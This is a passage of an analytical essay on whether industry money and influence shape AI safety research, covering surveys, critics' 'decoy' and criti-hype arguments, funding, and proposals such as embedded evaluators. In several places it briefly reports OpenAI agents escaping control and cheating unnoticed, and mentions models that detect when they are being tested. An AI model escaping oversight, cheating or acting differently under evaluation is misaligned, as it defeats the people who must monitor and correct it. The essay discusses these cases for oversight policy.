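Opinion has probably shifted since most of these surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Support for a slowdown is better evidence against the advertising theory than a high estimate of danger, because a warning might help to sell a product but a halt would delay the next one.

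### What company leaders said earlier

Dario Amodei's history is Alexander's best evidence that company leaders feared AI before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he joined a debate with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the risk of superintelligence (the record is 62 pages long). In a 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI, Amodei described the fear that companies in an arms race would neglect safety, and hoped that they could learn to cooperate.

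Amodei also acted on this fear inside OpenAI by hiring Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as its policy and ethics adviser in 2017. Hedley suggested to executives that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers this correctly, at least one leader saw cooperation on safety as a poor way to make money.

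Other founders also warned about AI early. Musk compared developing it to "summoning the demon" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Soon afterwards, he called for governments to regulate it.

These records make it very unlikely that the companies invented the danger for commercial reasons. But the founders' fears turned out to help their companies. The argument that a more careful company was needed because careless people might build a dangerous machine attracted staff and money, including early support from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn.

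Selection can also explain why people with these views ended up in charge. Many people were worried about AI in 2013, and some concluded that nobody should build it. The ones who went on to lead companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars thought that AI was extremely dangerous and that they should build it anyway. They can be completely sincere, as the heart-drug researchers were in Holman and Bruner's account, but investors still had good reason to prefer them to people who wanted to stop.

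Alexander's evidence therefore supports the claim that the warning is sincere more strongly than it supports the conclusion the companies draw from it. A critic can accept that Amodei has feared AI since 2013 and still ask whether, without investors, he would still believe that Anthropic should be among those building it.

### Whether the plots would work

Alexander's claim that the plots would be foolish is weaker evidence than the other two. Companies sometimes carry out foolish plans, and they can benefit from something they never planned.

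The theory that AI companies warn about extinction to advertise their products is hard to judge without data on customers. A company can show off a product's power by publishing test results, which don't frighten anyone, but warnings get far more coverage. A simple experiment would show business customers the same product with and without its maker's warning about extinction, then ask what they would pay for it. A higher price with the warning would support the theory.

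The theory that large companies use regulation to shut out rivals fits some rules better than others. It fits SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic harms, poorly, because the bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and OpenAI opposed it. A licence required of every developer would fit the theory much better, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over far more sales.

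Company employees made a different request in their July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for American support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. Slowing the frontier would hold back the signatories' own employers. It could still help those companies if it also stopped rivals from catching up, or hurt them if rivals kept going. The letter doesn't specify how governments would use the tools, so it doesn't settle which would happen.

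Critics can also accept that the warnings are sincere but object to their results. Matthew Petti argued in the magazine Reason in September 2026 that leading AI developers and those who fear the technology share an "almost religious belief" in superintelligence. Petti thinks this belief leads them to support rules that would leave an unaccountable monopoly in control of AI and deprive the public of the means to understand it or defend themselves. Alexander's first two reasons don't contradict this, since Petti agrees that the fear is real. The dispute is about whether the proposed rules would concentrate power, which opinion surveys can't determine.

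Companies may also gain influence because officials know less than they do. Several respondents to *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security experts, warned that policymakers rely too heavily on industry's claims, which lets companies steer policy towards profit. This is expert opinion, not a measurement, but the influence it describes doesn't depend on whether a company's claims are alarming or reassuring, or on whether the company believes them.

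### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

The distraction theory has had the most direct test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published their study in the journal *PNAS* in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick convenient results later. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described immediate effects on society such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about different kinds of harm.

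Reading the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. If fear of extinction distracted people, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Across the experiments, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential risk.

Other surveys fit this result. In a British survey from 2023, the year extinction warnings first became major news, people choosing from a list of AI's possible harms most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers had the same top three. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten US adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, so most of the public evidently sees no need to choose between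 the two.

The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that stories about extinction make readers care less about bias or surveillance. But many critics claim instead that extinction risk takes newspaper space, research money and legislators' time away from those problems. These resources are limited, whereas a person can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. If a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI and gives six of them to catastrophic risk, only four remain for everything else, however concerned its members are about discrimination.

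Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not how donors spend research money, which stories editors choose or how legislators use their time. The distraction theory could therefore be right about institutions even if it is wrong about readers. But it could be wrong about institutions too. Warnings of extinction might persuade an editor to hire a full-time AI reporter, who might then also write more about surveillance. Counting articles, grants and hearings before and after a burst of warnings would test this better than asking people how they feel.

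The experiments also measured the effect of reading a few headlines, whereas in the autumn of 2026 the public heard such warnings for weeks, often from company staff. Repetition could have effects that a short experiment misses, although the American poll from September 2026 shows no sign that people had stopped caring about jobs.

### Company money and readers' trust

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether doctors judge a drug trial differently when a company paid for it. They sent American doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or gave no funder. The 269 doctors who replied could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, but they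 were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when the summary named a company as the funder as when it named the NIH.

The doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials as much as weak ones. That makes sense if company funding can bias a study in ways that a summary doesn't reveal. But it also gives a company less credit when it pays for excellent research, and patients could miss out on a good drug. Disclosure rules in AI safety might similarly lead readers to dismiss sound work by company scientists along with weaker work.

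Readers of AI safety research would also find it harder to know which way to adjust for a company's interests. Readers know that a drug company wants its drug to work, but they disagree about whether an AI company gains or loses from a report that its model is dangerous. The same disclosure could therefore lead some readers to suspect that the report overstates the danger and others to suspect that it understates it.

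These experiments are about readers, and trust can fall whether or not the money has changed anything in the research. **No experiment has tested whether company money changes the findings of AI safety research.**

Forensic psychology offers a model for such an experiment. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous, even though the experts were using standard scoring systems meant to limit the effect of personal opinion.

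Researchers could give AI evaluators identical records of a model's behaviour, tell half of them that its developer was paying them and the other half that a public body was, and compare how dangerous the two groups judged the model to be. Random assignment would ensure that any difference was not due to the company choosing evaluators who already agreed with it. For the same reason, the experiment could not detect selection by funding. It also could not measure agenda capture, because the researchers would have chosen the question.

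## How AI safety has changed technology criticism

Critics of technology also choose which questions to study, and AI safety now competes with them for grants, news coverage and officials' time. Few researchers have measured how this competition has affected technology criticism. Two teams have compared published research on AI safety and AI ethics, the latter being the academic field that overlaps most with technology criticism. An anthropologist has measured how much of one large conference was about AI.

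### How far apart the two fields are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these down to 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. About 45% used only safety terms, such as "reward hacking", 46% used only ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and 9% used both.

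They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set. Of the links between co-authors, 83% joined people from the same camp. The camps are similar in size, so the figure would be about half if people had picked co-authors without regard to camp.

The gap between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is real but smaller than the 83% figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83% as links between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be right, because a joint paper counts toward both co-authors' labels. Someone with only safety papers could never have written one with someone who has only ethics papers, so there would be no links between the camps. The published percentages are consistent only if the calculation put every author in one camp or the other, including the 51% who had used terms from both. The method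 also makes co-authors look alike. Two people whose only two papers were written together will always be put in the same camp, even in a field without factions.

The study's other headline result is weaker. In the abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute over 85% of the connections between the camps to 5% of papers, but their results table covers authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link someone in safety to someone in ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. In most sciences, a few people have many co-authors, and that explains nearly all of this result.

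A third measure is the share of pairs of people who can reach each other in five steps through co-authors. Among pairs with one person from each camp, 16.9% could, compared with 21.5% when the camp labels were random, which is good evidence of some separation. However, only 15.0% of pairs within ethics could reach each other, compared with 23.6% within safety. On this measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. AI ethics seems to be a scattered field, which may explain part of its distance from AI safety.

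The study pools six years of papers, so it can't show whether the camps are moving apart. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) tracked change over time by comparing 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, using software that scores how similar two abstracts are. The two literatures have become more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved toward the average ethics paper. If AI safety had pulled ethics researchers onto its agenda, we would expect ethics papers to have moved toward safety papers instead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound the same. Another possible reason is that safety researchers now study chatbots that huge numbers of people use, so they write more about people.

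Both studies leave out most of the books, journals and journalism in which technology criticism appears.

### A quarter of one conference

In *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, Nafus (2026) counted the items about AI in the programme of a recent Seattle meeting of the Society for Social Studies of Science, an association for science and technology studies. Of 1,389 talks, panels and other sessions, 329 (24%) were clearly about AI. The share could be higher, because Nafus worked mainly from titles and left out talks on social media, robotics and data in general. Nafus can't recall another topic in twenty years becoming this widespread, but did not count earlier programmes.

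Nafus thinks much of this work is good but worries about what it displaces. Although nobody can list the papers scholars would otherwise have written, Nafus points to a skill they may be losing. When Annemarie Mol wrote a well-known book about atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries, she had to show readers why it mattered to people who didn't study it. Scholars who write about AI can skip that step because everyone already assumes that AI matters, so they never have to consider whether it deserves their attention.

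The essay is stronger evidence for AI's effect on the field than for AI safety's effect. Nafus blames funders who reserve money for AI, universities that advertise jobs for AI specialists, the media, and large technology companies. All four would probably have drawn scholars to AI after the release of ChatGPT even if nobody had warned of human extinction.

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, argued in 2024 that critics chase the newest hyped technology because it brings them citations, book contracts and grants. The education researcher Neil Selwyn, who summarises this argument in *Start Where the Pain Is* (Critical Studies of Education & Technology), admits to the same temptation. Critics can easily attack emotion-detecting software in classrooms without checking whether schools use it, and hardly any schools do.

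Vinsel recommends starting with people's suffering, such as unsafe housing or insecure work, and then asking what part technology plays in it. One of his models is Julia Ticona's study of precarious workers, which recruited participants in places like phone shops and petrol stations and examined how they used their phones at work. This approach suggests that ordinary technology that causes ordinary trouble is one answer to Nafus's question about what goes unstudied. But it may now lead researchers to AI more often than it did in 2024, because many more people encounter AI at work.

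### Five decoys

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026), Vertesi, boyd and colleagues argue that critics who do study AI mostly focus on the wrong things. They aimed the paper at the attendees of FAccT, the main AI ethics conference, where they presented it.

They use the term "Project of AI" for the way companies and investors arrange chips, data centres, money and laws to their own advantage. They draw on the sociologist Manuel Castells, who studied Rupert Murdoch's media empire and concluded that the most powerful people in an information society are those who can build and connect networks. A decoy is a topic that seems to offer a way to hold the industry to account but keeps attention away from this network. It also helps the network grow, because everyone who joins the debate makes AI seem more important. Companies create some decoys on purpose, and well-meaning critics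 create others.

| Decoy | What people argue about | What Vertesi and colleagues think they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | What AI really is and what it can do | How a vague label attracts money to anything called AI |
| Inevitability | When advanced AI will arrive and how to prepare | That investors and governments are choosing to build it |
| Disruption | How many jobs AI will replace | How companies use AI to justify ordinary layoffs and move work abroad |
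| Safety | Whether a model is reliable, aligned or an existential threat | Who gains wealth and power from building it |
| Regulatory | Which rules AI products should follow | How established companies use rules to protect their position |

Critics who see "safety" as a decoy think it works partly because the word is vague. A company can use it to tell investors that its product is better than a rival's and to tell the public that it takes extinction seriously. These critics also think that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as best placed to prevent it. Companies sponsor safety conferences and research, which calms other critics, while continuing to release models without effective safeguards.

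Vertesi and colleagues make a similar argument about regulation. They compare Altman, who asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license AI developers, to the railroad owners who learned that laws they had helped write could keep newcomers out. They would prefer stronger antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on capital gains and fewer tax loopholes. They also see promise in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant companies more than particular products.

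This extends the idea of agenda capture to the critics. A scholar who has never taken company money can still serve the industry by studying the wrong thing, so funding records could not reveal the problem.

### Criti-hype

In 2021 Vinsel named a related mistake "criti-hype." *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes it as criticism that both needs and feeds on hype, because critics exaggerate a technology's powers to make its dangers seem greater. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applies the idea to warnings of human extinction from AI. The hosts admit that Vice itself is often fond of such warnings.

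*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) shows how criti-hype could lead to bad laws. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that emotion recognition systems could help governments spot dissidents in public with great accuracy. If legislators had agreed and banned the systems at protests, they would have accepted the manufacturers' claim that software can read emotions from a face. Employers and police could then have kept using the software in job interviews and criminal investigations, with more confidence than before. A critic who first asked whether the product worked could have objected to all of these uses.

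The charge of criti-hype is easier to test than the decoy argument because criti-hype requires a false claim, while a decoy can consist entirely of accurate criticism. Checking whether the software can read emotions would show whether Merkley's warning was criti-hype or correct.

In *Research as Resistance*, Sramek and Yatani (2025) study human-computer interaction, a field whose main conference in 2024 included hundreds of papers on new uses for generative AI. They argue that both this enthusiasm and warnings about a machine takeover add to the hype, because both bring the technology attention and investment. But they also recommend that researchers sound the alarm when there is evidence of serious harm. They must therefore think that alarms backed by evidence do more than feed the hype.

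### What would count against the decoy argument

Vertesi and colleagues think that praise helps the industry by raising expectations and that criticism often helps it by keeping AI at the centre of attention. Their argument can still be tested, because they also name measures that they think would hurt the industry, such as antitrust enforcement. It can therefore be read as a prediction that action against ownership and finance will reduce the companies' money and market power, and that criticism of technical details will not.

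The history of facial recognition fits that prediction poorly. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru were criticizing a technical detail. In June 2020, after further audits and during large protests against police violence, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell theirs to American police for the time being.

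Vertesi and colleagues could reply that the protests mattered more than the audits, and that the companies gave up a small line of business while keeping their data centres. Both points are reasonable. But anyone who makes the second should say beforehand how large a loss would count against the argument, because otherwise every success of technical criticism will look too small to matter.

Investment would provide another test. If warnings of catastrophe attract investors, companies whose leaders make such warnings should raise money on better terms than equally capable companies whose leaders don't. Researchers could also check whether share prices rise or fall in the days after a prominent warning.

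The argument is also hard for critics to act on. Vertesi and colleagues call biased algorithms and suicides involving chatbots reprehensible harms and say they don't want to belittle work on such issues, but they also think that attention to these harms becomes part of the Project of AI. A bereaved family's lawyer needs to know what the chatbot said and why, and a higher capital gains tax would not provide that information.

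### If the danger is real

Even if talk of catastrophe helps AI companies, a catastrophe may still be likely, because a company can profit from a true warning. Makers of smoke alarms, for example, benefit when people worry about fire, which is a real danger.

Vertesi and colleagues try to avoid the issue by arguing that society will have to live with the industry's concentrated power whether or not human-level AI appears. This argument is persuasive if AI falls short of human level, or if it reaches that level and stays under control. It fails if a powerful system escapes control and does lasting damage, because technical work on how to stop that system would then have been more urgent than studying who owned it.

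Critics who dismiss the danger also risk falling behind the evidence. In 2025 Sramek and Yatani wrote that researchers were right to avoid debates about theoretical dangers that had "no empirical basis". The escape of OpenAI's agents the next year gave people who study loss of control a real incident to examine, though it was far from a takeover of the world. Critics can also make the opposite mistake to criti-hype and underrate a technology because they distrust the people selling it, which can leave the public unprepared.

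A critic who accepts that AI is dangerous still has good reason to study money and power. Investors' expectations partly determine whether a company can afford to leave the race that Jacob Coxon described when he resigned from Anthropic, and whoever controls the data centres can shut them down. By Vertesi and colleagues' definition, safety research becomes a decoy only when it sets aside questions about money and power.

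### Safety as a property of institutions

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) keeps the word "safety" but gives it a wider meaning. Dobbe wrote it in response to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had just published. It draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has studied accidents in software-based systems for decades. In that discipline, safety is a property of a whole system, including its users, managers, work rules and regulators, so no one can establish that an AI model is safe by examining the model alone.

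Dobbe's main complaint is that AI safety researchers confuse safety with reliability, which is whether a component does what it should. A facial recognition system could work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority, so reliability isn't enough for safety. It isn't always necessary either. Weather forecasts for pilots are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

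OpenAI failed to act on early signs that its agents were escaping, which fits this view. Studying only the model would explain why the agents cheated but not why nobody stopped them.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because engineers can judge safety only for a particular use and a general-purpose model has none. Where lives are at stake, Dobbe would often prefer simpler systems that people can understand. This approach would suit a hospital choosing software, but it helps less with powerful general-purpose models that companies have already built, especially if those models can leave the setting assumed in the safety analysis.

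Dobbe's position is the easiest of those considered here to reconcile with both sides, because it takes accidents seriously and treats commercial pressure as one of their causes. Vertesi and colleagues also write that safety always comes down to organisations, institutions and resources, so they would have little reason to call this kind of research a decoy.

### Shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would rather the two camps work together on particular problems. They describe four ways the camps can treat each other: they can try to discredit each other, ignore each other, share conferences without discussing their disagreements, or look for common ground while being open about where they differ. They favour the last, and they think problems are easier to share than communities or moral outlooks.

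One researcher read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk. Ethics and safety researchers both studied badly designed benchmarks, secrecy about training data, weak governance, malicious use and models that nobody can explain. Only ethics researchers paid much attention to software that manages workers, the lack of a way to appeal automated decisions, and the unequal effects of environmental damage. Safety researchers did most of the work on AI systems that collude or improve themselves.

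Benchmarks look like a promising place to start, since both camps complain that companies and researchers use poorly specified tests that produce inflated scores. Explanation methods are harder to share because one that helps an ethics researcher could be useless to a safety researcher, and vice versa. The ethics researcher may want to tell someone why a bank refused them a loan and what they could do about it, while the safety researcher may want to trace a deceptive answer through a model's inner workings.

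Critics who fear capture may also distrust the plan. The safety papers include work from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so finding common ground with AI safety partly means finding it with these companies. Most of the shared problems are technical, and Vertesi and colleagues might see them as decoys. But governance is one of the shared problems, and a scholar who joins a project on benchmarks can still write about monopoly.

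### Refusing the frame

Some critics reject the terms of the debate. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies how automated systems affect society. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to treating superintelligence as an inevitable event that everyone must prepare for. They argue that this shifts the question from which AI systems a democracy wants to how to control systems that are coming anyway.

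Müller and Spielkamp also object to the arithmetic of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Longtermists argue that if trillions of people might live in the future, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any present injustice. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probabilities are only opinions, and that human rights shouldn't be weighed in such a calculation. They also describe another way disaster could happen: human rights violations could erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any large threat. They think longtermists neglect this possibility because it is harder to model.

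These are good objections to arguments that rest on tiny probabilities. But many people who fear AI don't need such arguments. A 10% chance that AI would kill all eight billion people alive today would mean 800 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Someone who doubts the 10% has to dispute the evidence for it, which rejecting longtermism doesn't do.

Müller and Spielkamp also argue that longtermists focus on risks that don't threaten current business models. This is true of much technical research, but a binding limit on training new models would threaten a frontier company's business more than most rules about bias would.

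Refusing to engage with a technology also has a practical drawback. Sramek and Yatani agree that scholars should sometimes do so, but warn that it can leave the discussion to uncritical voices. AlgorithmWatch, which rejects the industry's account of the future, reduces this risk by doing its own investigations of the industry's products, for instance into whether chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation worked in German and Swiss elections.

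### The capture charge in new hands

In September 2026, opponents of regulation took up the claim that AI safety serves hidden interests. After Coxon's resignation post, which had over 170 million views, Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts. Dozens of accounts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", linked AI safety to the "woke left", attacked METR or argued that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary. Johnston sorted the posts into nine such lines of attack, all of which became much more common after the resignation.

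Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that oppose AI regulation. Others had no known ties to industry, and a few belonged to people on the left who regard safety fears as hype. Johnston chose the accounts because they were spreading these attacks, so the study can't show what share of all sceptics have industry ties. The sudden rise might reflect a coordinated campaign, or people reacting to a post that almost everyone had seen. Johnston also has a side in this dispute, as the founder of the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed.

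Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that officials joined the attacks on effective altruism. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology dangerous. According to Forlini, opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to laws. Despite these attacks, 63% of Americans said in a recent poll that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

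The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks some of the same organisations that left-wing and academic critics do, but for nearly the opposite reason. Bak-Coleman worries that evaluators such as METR are too close to AI companies, while the foundation fears they will gain power over the companies, as it believes content moderators did over social media. Its evidence includes the political opinions of METR's chief executive and METR's work with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government. It also objects that some safety experts used to study disinformation. Many critics of technology companies have worked in that field too, so the foundation may target them next.

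The campaign is evidence against a simple version of the decoy argument. If talk of catastrophe reliably helped the industry, its investors and political allies would have little reason to fight such talk. Vertesi and colleagues can reply that companies and investors also compete, and that Anthropic might gain from warnings that hurt Andreessen Horowitz. That is plausible, but it means the industry has no single interest that a decoy could serve.

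The charge that industry has captured AI safety research now meets much of their definition of a decoy. It looks like a way to hold companies to account, it keeps critics busy arguing over who is compromised, and some investors benefit from the result. Critics who don't see this as a reason to drop the charge should be slower to dismiss other people's work just because it suits a company.

Critics can protect themselves by saying what they want done about capture. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a newspaper column, notes that the US Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airline in 40 years. That is a strong reason not to let an agency decide who may build AI, but it is no argument against outside testing or making companies pay for the harm they cause. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) rejects both Trump's view that AI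 needs no regulation and the idea of leaving the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI. A venture capital firm would also find it hard to endorse the antitrust action and taxes that Vertesi and colleagues propose.

Buolamwini and other well-known critics made a similar choice that month when they signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. They would evidently rather make the evaluators more independent than do without them.

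### Who pays the critics

Critics' own funding deserves the same scrutiny. In their acknowledgements, boyd thanks the Sloan Foundation and Cornell University, while Alex Taylor, another of the paper's four authors, names a British research programme and a public research council. None of these funders is an AI company. But Nafus ran a research lab at Intel, and boyd spent many years at Microsoft Research. As with METR's staff, having worked in the industry could make critics more sympathetic to it or better informed about its faults.

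Technology fortunes fund criticism as well as safety research. The Omidyar Network, whose money comes from the founder of eBay, helped fund Strauss and colleagues' critical study of what AI companies publish. Ties to industry are often closer in AI ethics, as Abdalla and Abdalla found among professors at leading universities.

Foundations that fund technology critics can influence the field, but most don't profit from a particular finding about AI, so they have a weaker interest in the results than companies do. Some may still have an interest, such as a foundation that wants tougher antitrust law and can choose scholars who already support it. The foundation would then be selecting for that view through its funding, even if the scholars were sincere.

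Critics have described a change in their own research. Vertesi and colleagues recall that in 2023, organisations seeking grants suddenly had to present their work as contributing to AI or criticising it. Nafus reports that many scholars can't afford to refuse money reserved for AI, and admits becoming skilled at presenting other interests as work on AI. Funders have therefore influenced which questions critics study, much as companies allegedly have in AI safety. The critics' conclusions may be unaffected, but under the middle version of the charge against AI safety, the safety researchers' conclusions may be unaffected too.

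Critics depend less on AI companies than safety evaluators do. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to see unreleased models, while a scholar with a foundation grant can attack Anthropic repeatedly without losing access or funding. The same scholar might hesitate to criticise the foundation. Critics are therefore a better source on AI companies than on philanthropy, which now funds much of the work on both sides of the argument.

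Critics also share one interest with the companies. If Vinsel is right about the rewards of hyped topics, people who write about AI gain when the public thinks AI is important, whether they praise or condemn it. Grant disclosures don't reveal this interest, because it comes from the market for writing about AI and not from any single funder.

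## What would make research and criticism more independent

Most proposals for protecting AI research from industry influence come from fields that have faced the problem for longer, such as medicine and nuclear power. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give one of the fullest lists in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. They want to make the influence easier to see and harder to exert, but they don't want to separate companies from universities, because cooperation gives academics data they couldn't get elsewhere.

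### Disclosure and registration

The easiest safeguard to adopt is disclosure. Journals could repeatedly ask authors, reviewers and editors about industry money, data and past collaborations, and retract papers whose authors hid such ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found papers that acknowledged company funding but declared no competing interests, and they suspect that many researchers don't consider the money a conflict. In American medicine, disclosure depends less on researchers' judgement, because drug and device makers must report their payments to doctors and the government publishes them.

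Disclosure helps readers discount a finding, but it doesn't change who gets funded or what they study. It would have more effect if public funders used disclosures to identify and ignore company-funded work when judging applicants. This approach helped in Holman and Bruner's simulation.

Registration, in which researchers publicly record their plans before they see the data, is meant to keep them from quietly dropping unwelcome results. Meta's joint study of the 2020 US election followed this practice, though one of its papers disclosed three dozen departures from the plan. It later emerged that Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the election. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution.

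A company can also look at its data first and register only studies likely to turn out well. Registering every experiment would prevent this. If AI companies had to log each safety test before running it, outsiders could see what share of the tests led to a publication, even if the results stayed secret. But a register can't list questions that nobody asked, so it does little about agenda capture. Registration can also put independent researchers at a disadvantage, because they often reanalyse existing data, which some advocates of registration consider unsuitable for it.

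### Pooled money and public computing power

In a pooled fund, several donors contribute and somebody else chooses the projects, so a company can't reward one researcher or cancel another's contract. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980 with money from car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Industry groups had disputed a link between fine particles and early death, and in 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that confirmed it.

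MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who now runs the audit organisation AVERI, has raised the idea of using pooled industry funding to pay for audits of AI companies. AVERI took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind. It refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits for using six technology companies' models. Credits can't pay salaries, but an auditor that relied on them would be in trouble if a company withdrew them.

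Whoever runs a pooled research fund can still favour researchers whose views they like. Donors can also stop contributing if they dislike the results, unless the law makes them pay.

Public computing power would let academics run experiments that no company wants to pay for. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has about 5,400 specialised chips. That is plenty for studying models that anyone can download, but roughly a twentieth of the number used to train a leading model that year. An American pilot scheme that began in 2024 relied partly on resources donated by companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Even a much larger public machine wouldn't help someone who needs to examine a closed model.

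### Legal protection and data on real use

Outsiders can test a released product without the company's cooperation, but they may face a lawsuit or lose their accounts. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after it reported a rise in hate speech on the platform using data collected without permission. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. In a partial precedent, the US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith computer security researchers under the main federal hacking law, though companies can still sue them.

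A safe harbour would reduce self-censorship, but it wouldn't give anyone new information. Researchers need records of how people use AI products and how the products respond to study what happens after release. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues, who found the gap in post-deployment research, argue that such research is increasingly feasible because businesses already use standard software to log what their AI systems do. They also think companies will probably need some protection from liability before they share these logs. That protection would be a problem if it stopped people harmed by a product from using the logs in court.

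The EU's Digital Services Act is the main legal precedent for giving researchers access to company data. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, but the act doesn't give them a general right to see how people use AI models. Earlier voluntary schemes suggest that a right to data may not be enough. Academics in Meta's Social Science One programme waited almost two years for their data and couldn't check it against another source. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure "clean rooms", like those that hold US census records, with an independent board deciding who may enter. This would protect users' privacy and stop companies from choosing who studies them, but outsiders would still have to trust that the company had supplied complete data.

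### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of several frontier companies proposed letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the escape of OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and some models can tell when someone is testing them.

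The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published on 18 September, sets out rules on ownership and payment. It also says that evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including to offices and private conversations with staff. It says companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise, let them publish their disagreements, and not retaliate against unflattering findings, for instance with lawsuits. The letter describes embedding evaluators as a complement to wider access for independent researchers and greater public transparency.

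Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published its own principles a few days later. One was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. In November, OpenAI began pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Transluce disclosed its terms in unusual detail in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so we can compare them with the letter, which several of its own leaders signed:

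| Issue | What the letter asks for | Transluce's six-week pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior staff doing comparable risk assessments | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redactions | Only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security | Intellectual property and "other non-public information" |
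| Unreleased models | Public release of findings, subject to those redactions | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
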